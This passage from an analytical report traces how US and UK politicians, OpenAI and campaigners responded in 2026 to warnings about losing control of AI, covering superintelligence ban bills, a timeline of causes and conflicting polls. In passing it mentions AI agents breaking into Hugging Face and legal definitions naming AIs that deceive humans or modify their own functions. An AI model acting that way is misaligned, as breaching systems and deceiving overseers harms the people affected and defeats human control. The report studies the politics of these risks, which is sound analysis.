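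Few of them had taken an earlier position clear enough to show that they had changed their minds. The best-documented shift is Ted Cruz's. He had argued that regulation would put the United States behind China, but on a television talk show that week he pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks". He was also negotiating the Senate's AI safety bill, though he may have supported it partly because it would override state laws. Sanders was already convinced, but he went from asking for a halt to data centres in March to asking for a permanent ban on superintelligence in September.

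OpenAI also changed its position. In April, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, blamed "doomers" for the firebombing of Sam Altman's home. On 9 September he wrote that the company was lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements, and for global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". Its willingness to slow down was the larger change, because OpenAI had already said in 2024, when it opposed SB 1047, that Congress should set the rules.

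### Who dismissed the warnings

On 10 September President Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction but was worried about losing the race to China. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon also rejected the warning. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, planned a vote on a bill about data centres but gave no sign of wanting wider rules. The House had four working days left before the November election.

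The top Democrat on a House committee also dismissed Coxon's warning. Speaking anonymously, the lawmaker told Solender that Coxon was mistaken and that a person who arrives with "extreme predictions like that usually undermines their credibility".

This is the clearest statement by any legislator that speaking openly about extinction hurts advocates. The word "usually" suggests that the lawmaker was describing earlier meetings as well as one resignation. But this is one anonymous opinion, and the same lawmaker agreed that Congress needed a better understanding of AI and supported a proposed committee on the subject, partly so that other people's staff could do the work. A warning can therefore damage the speaker's standing with a listener who still supports part of the response.

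### Where the American ban came from

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, and published the bill on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. OpenAI released a new model, Astra, on the day of the announcement.

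Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence in two ways. One definition covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A new federal department would enforce the ban, and development of advanced AI would stop until that department had safety rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

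The bill's "match or exceed" threshold is lower than most definitions of superintelligence, which require AI to be far better than people. This makes the bill easier to attack on grounds unrelated to extinction. Reason magazine argued in a November headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI. That month, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

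The sponsors never use the word "extinction" in their announcement. Sanders talks about companies losing control of their technology, and Casar about danger to Americans' "security, freedom, and lives". As evidence, they cite the July break-in, the new viruses, and old promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous. They don't credit MIRI, ControlAI or PauseAI.

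But Sanders had met Yudkowsky and Soares months earlier, so the lack of a credit doesn't rule out their influence. The bill's wording may also reflect ControlAI's influence. It would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). ControlAI has long asked for restrictions on precursors to superintelligence, and it says it is working on similar bans outside Britain. But its main example of a precursor is automated AI research, and two sets of drafters could easily have chosen the same ordinary word.

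Employees of AI companies openly backed the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thought the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. So Sanders could leave the strongest claim to people inside the industry. He did something similar at his private briefing for senators. Stan points out that he invited researchers, whereas the Senate's 2023 forums had asked technology executives which rules they could accept.

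Some people who share the sponsors' fears still wouldn't support the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". ITIF (2026) called the ban "a profound mistake" that would sacrifice medical and economic benefits. Its founder had dismissed the risk of extinction in April, so the summer's events hadn't persuaded everyone who was following the issue.

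### The British bill and Burnham's call for human control

The origins of the British ban are much clearer. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* says the group wrote it with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) also credits ControlAI. The group had a draft online by May, two months before the break-in. Alex Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September, which happened to be the day Coxon resigned.

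Sobel wrote openly in PoliticsHome that he had joined the coalition supporting ControlAI's call for binding regulation, and he described the danger as an "early warning shot". His speech in Parliament was mostly about security. He compared superintelligence to a rogue power inside Britain's data centres and said, "we need to take back control", echoing the Brexit campaign's slogan. Out-Law reports that the bill would create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a global ban, but that bills introduced this way very rarely pass without government support.

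The government rejected the bill within a week. Stan reported that Parliament was due to debate it again on 13 November. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found in October that the government was still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go or even which risks they should cover.

On 30 November, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point and start improving itself without human direction (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

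Burnham's compact partly answers the September letter from more than 70 parliamentarians, which had asked him to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. But they wanted a ban on superintelligence, and the compact as described doesn't include one. Burnham may also have chosen the G20 without prompting, because Britain was already due to lead it. The United States pressed other G20 members in September to regulate AI lightly, and Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" it. Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

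Neither ban has become law. The most concrete results came from California. Governor Newsom had signed the two bills on independent assessors and auditors by the time Congress took up Coxon's warning, so legislators must have been working on both well before then. On 18 September he ordered officials to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies, the closest thing to a binding measure that followed the warnings.

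### Four explanations for the greater openness

Real incidents, warnings from insiders, more capable AI and years of work by groups that spoke openly about extinction risk could each have made politicians more willing to discuss losing control of AI. The order of events helps to distinguish their effects.

| Political step in 2026 | Date | After the break-in? | After Coxon's resignation? |
|---|---|---|---|
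| House roundtable | 16 April | No | No |
| Sanders's forum on the existential threat | 30 April | No | No |
| ControlAI's draft British ban | By May | No | No |
| Sanders's letter calling for a pause | August | Yes | No |
| Announcement of the American ban | 3 September | Yes | No |
| Introduction of the British ban | 8 September | Yes | Same day |
| Calls for action by dozens of members of Congress | 8–11 September | Yes | Yes |
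| British letter backing a ban | 11 September | Yes | Yes, by three days |
| Burnham's call for human control | 30 November | Yes | Yes |

The incidents explain the reactions in August better than those in September. Sanders cited them when he asked for a pause, Hawley opened an investigation because of them, and the conservatives in Engagious's focus groups found the danger plausible only after hearing about one. But the public had known about the break-in for more than five weeks before dozens of members of Congress spoke up. The summer recess can't account for the whole delay, because the House was also in recess when Coxon resigned, and its members reacted online almost at once.

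That makes insiders the best explanation for the rush in September. People close to the Senate talks said Coxon's resignation was the main reason for their bill. He had also given up his equity, so it was harder to dismiss his warning as marketing. But company heads had already signed the extinction statement in 2023, and the 1,200 employees who asked for slower development in August caused far less alarm than Coxon alone, who had resigned and said that AI could kill everyone.

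The blunter message got far more attention, which gives some support to candid advocates. But Coxon spoke after weeks of alarming news and reportedly had professional help with publicity, so the comparison isn't a clean test. If the PR firm booked Soares in advance, as Pirate Wires' source claimed, insiders and campaigners also weren't entirely separate causes of the reaction.

More capable AI explains why members of Congress were already worried about Mythos in April, before the break-in. Lehane gave it as OpenAI's reason for changing course, writing of "a new chapter in AI capabilities". It can't explain a sudden change over three days, because models don't improve that quickly. Greater capability also doesn't always make politicians more cautious. For Trump, who told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins, a more powerful model was a reason to go faster. The first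 explanation also depends on capability, since weaker agents couldn't have broken into Hugging Face.

The argument that earlier campaigning mattered is strongest in Britain. By the summer, ControlAI had 125 supporters, a draft law and a willing sponsor, so Parliament had a bill to consider as soon as the subject became urgent. A letter with more than 70 signatures also probably took longer than three days to organise. However, Britain's new government had raised AI policy to Cabinet level, which could have made ministers more receptive regardless of what campaigners did.

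In the United States, the evidence that earlier briefings laid the groundwork for these reactions is mostly circumstantial. Reporters credit Coxon and the incidents, but they look for what set off a story and seldom ask who briefed a senator's aide the year before. ControlAI knows which congressional offices it had briefed by 8 September, so it could check whether those members spoke up sooner than members of the same party it had never met. Members who accept a briefing are probably more interested to begin with, so a difference would be weak evidence of influence, but finding no difference would count against it.

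A combination of the incidents and open warnings best fits the dates. In Washington, the incidents made it reasonable to ask for a pause, and Coxon then got dozens of members of Congress discussing what had been one senator's cause. In London, campaigners who spoke openly about the risk supplied the bill, and the news gave other people a reason to read it.

### What the polls measured

A rise in public fear of losing control of AI could also have made politicians bolder, but the two accounts that rely on the Seismic Foundation don't settle whether fear rose. One reports a fall from 67% to 36%, and the other, by Trippenbach and colleagues, reports a steady 60% or so.

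Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. A single round of interviews can't show a fall, so the 67% must come from an earlier survey. The claim that concern held steady also relies on two surveys, since Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2023 British government survey alongside Seismic's. A British sample and a five-country sample could easily give different answers even if nobody had changed their mind.

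Both accounts also seem to take their later figure from Seismic's 2025 survey, but concern is 36% in one and about 60% in the other. Most likely, the figures come from different questions or count different answers to the same question. Neither account includes the wording. Until someone compares answers to identical questions from similar samples, neither the reported fall in concern nor the reported stability is a safe basis for choosing a message.

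In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026). This is higher than either of Seismic's figures, but it isn't evidence of a rise. The Quinnipiac poll covered only Americans, asked about survival rather than control, took place in the month of the Anthropic warnings, and counted people who were only "somewhat" concerned.

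Showing a trend requires asking the same question more than once. Cappelletti reports such a trend in polling by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago, in which the share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from 41% to 53% in a year. So at least one present harm was also worrying more people by 2026. The 53% can't be compared directly with Quinnipiac's 73%, because it leaves out people who were only mildly concerned.

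The 73% makes it hard to argue that most Americans find the subject ridiculous, but it is weak evidence of how much they care about it. Trippenbach and colleagues reported in 2025 that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who supports a new AI committee, told Politico in September 2026 that AI was consistently one of the top issues for voters he met, if not the top one. If his constituents are typical, AI has become much more important to voters, though a politician campaigning on the subject will tend to meet people who care about it.

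### How far the older records still apply

In 2025 a lawmaker who talked about extinction risked looking strange, but one who does so now can quote Anthropic's employees and describe a real break-in. The share of British politicians who signed ControlAI's statement after a briefing and the number of officials who endorsed MIRI's book are therefore poor guides to how new listeners would respond. Relying on them would probably overstate how odd the message sounds today.

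Candor has become riskier in other ways. A Republican who warns about extinction now contradicts the president, who has said he isn't worried about it, and attacks on AI safety groups rose sharply after Coxon's resignation. Candid groups may also add less to the debate than they used to. MIRI justified its bluntness in 2024 partly by saying that almost nobody else was being blunt, but employees of the leading companies now give the same warning.

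The September warnings also came with dates. Coxon's runs to the end of the decade, so people can hold him to it in 2031. Hubinger's is harder to refute because it puts the chance of extinction within ten years at just over 10%. If that estimate is right, there is still nearly a 90% chance that humanity survives and critics call the warning a false alarm.

The older records can still help show whether candor could work without such events in the news. ControlAI's first 125 supporters signed before the break-in and before Coxon resigned, so neither event can have persuaded them.
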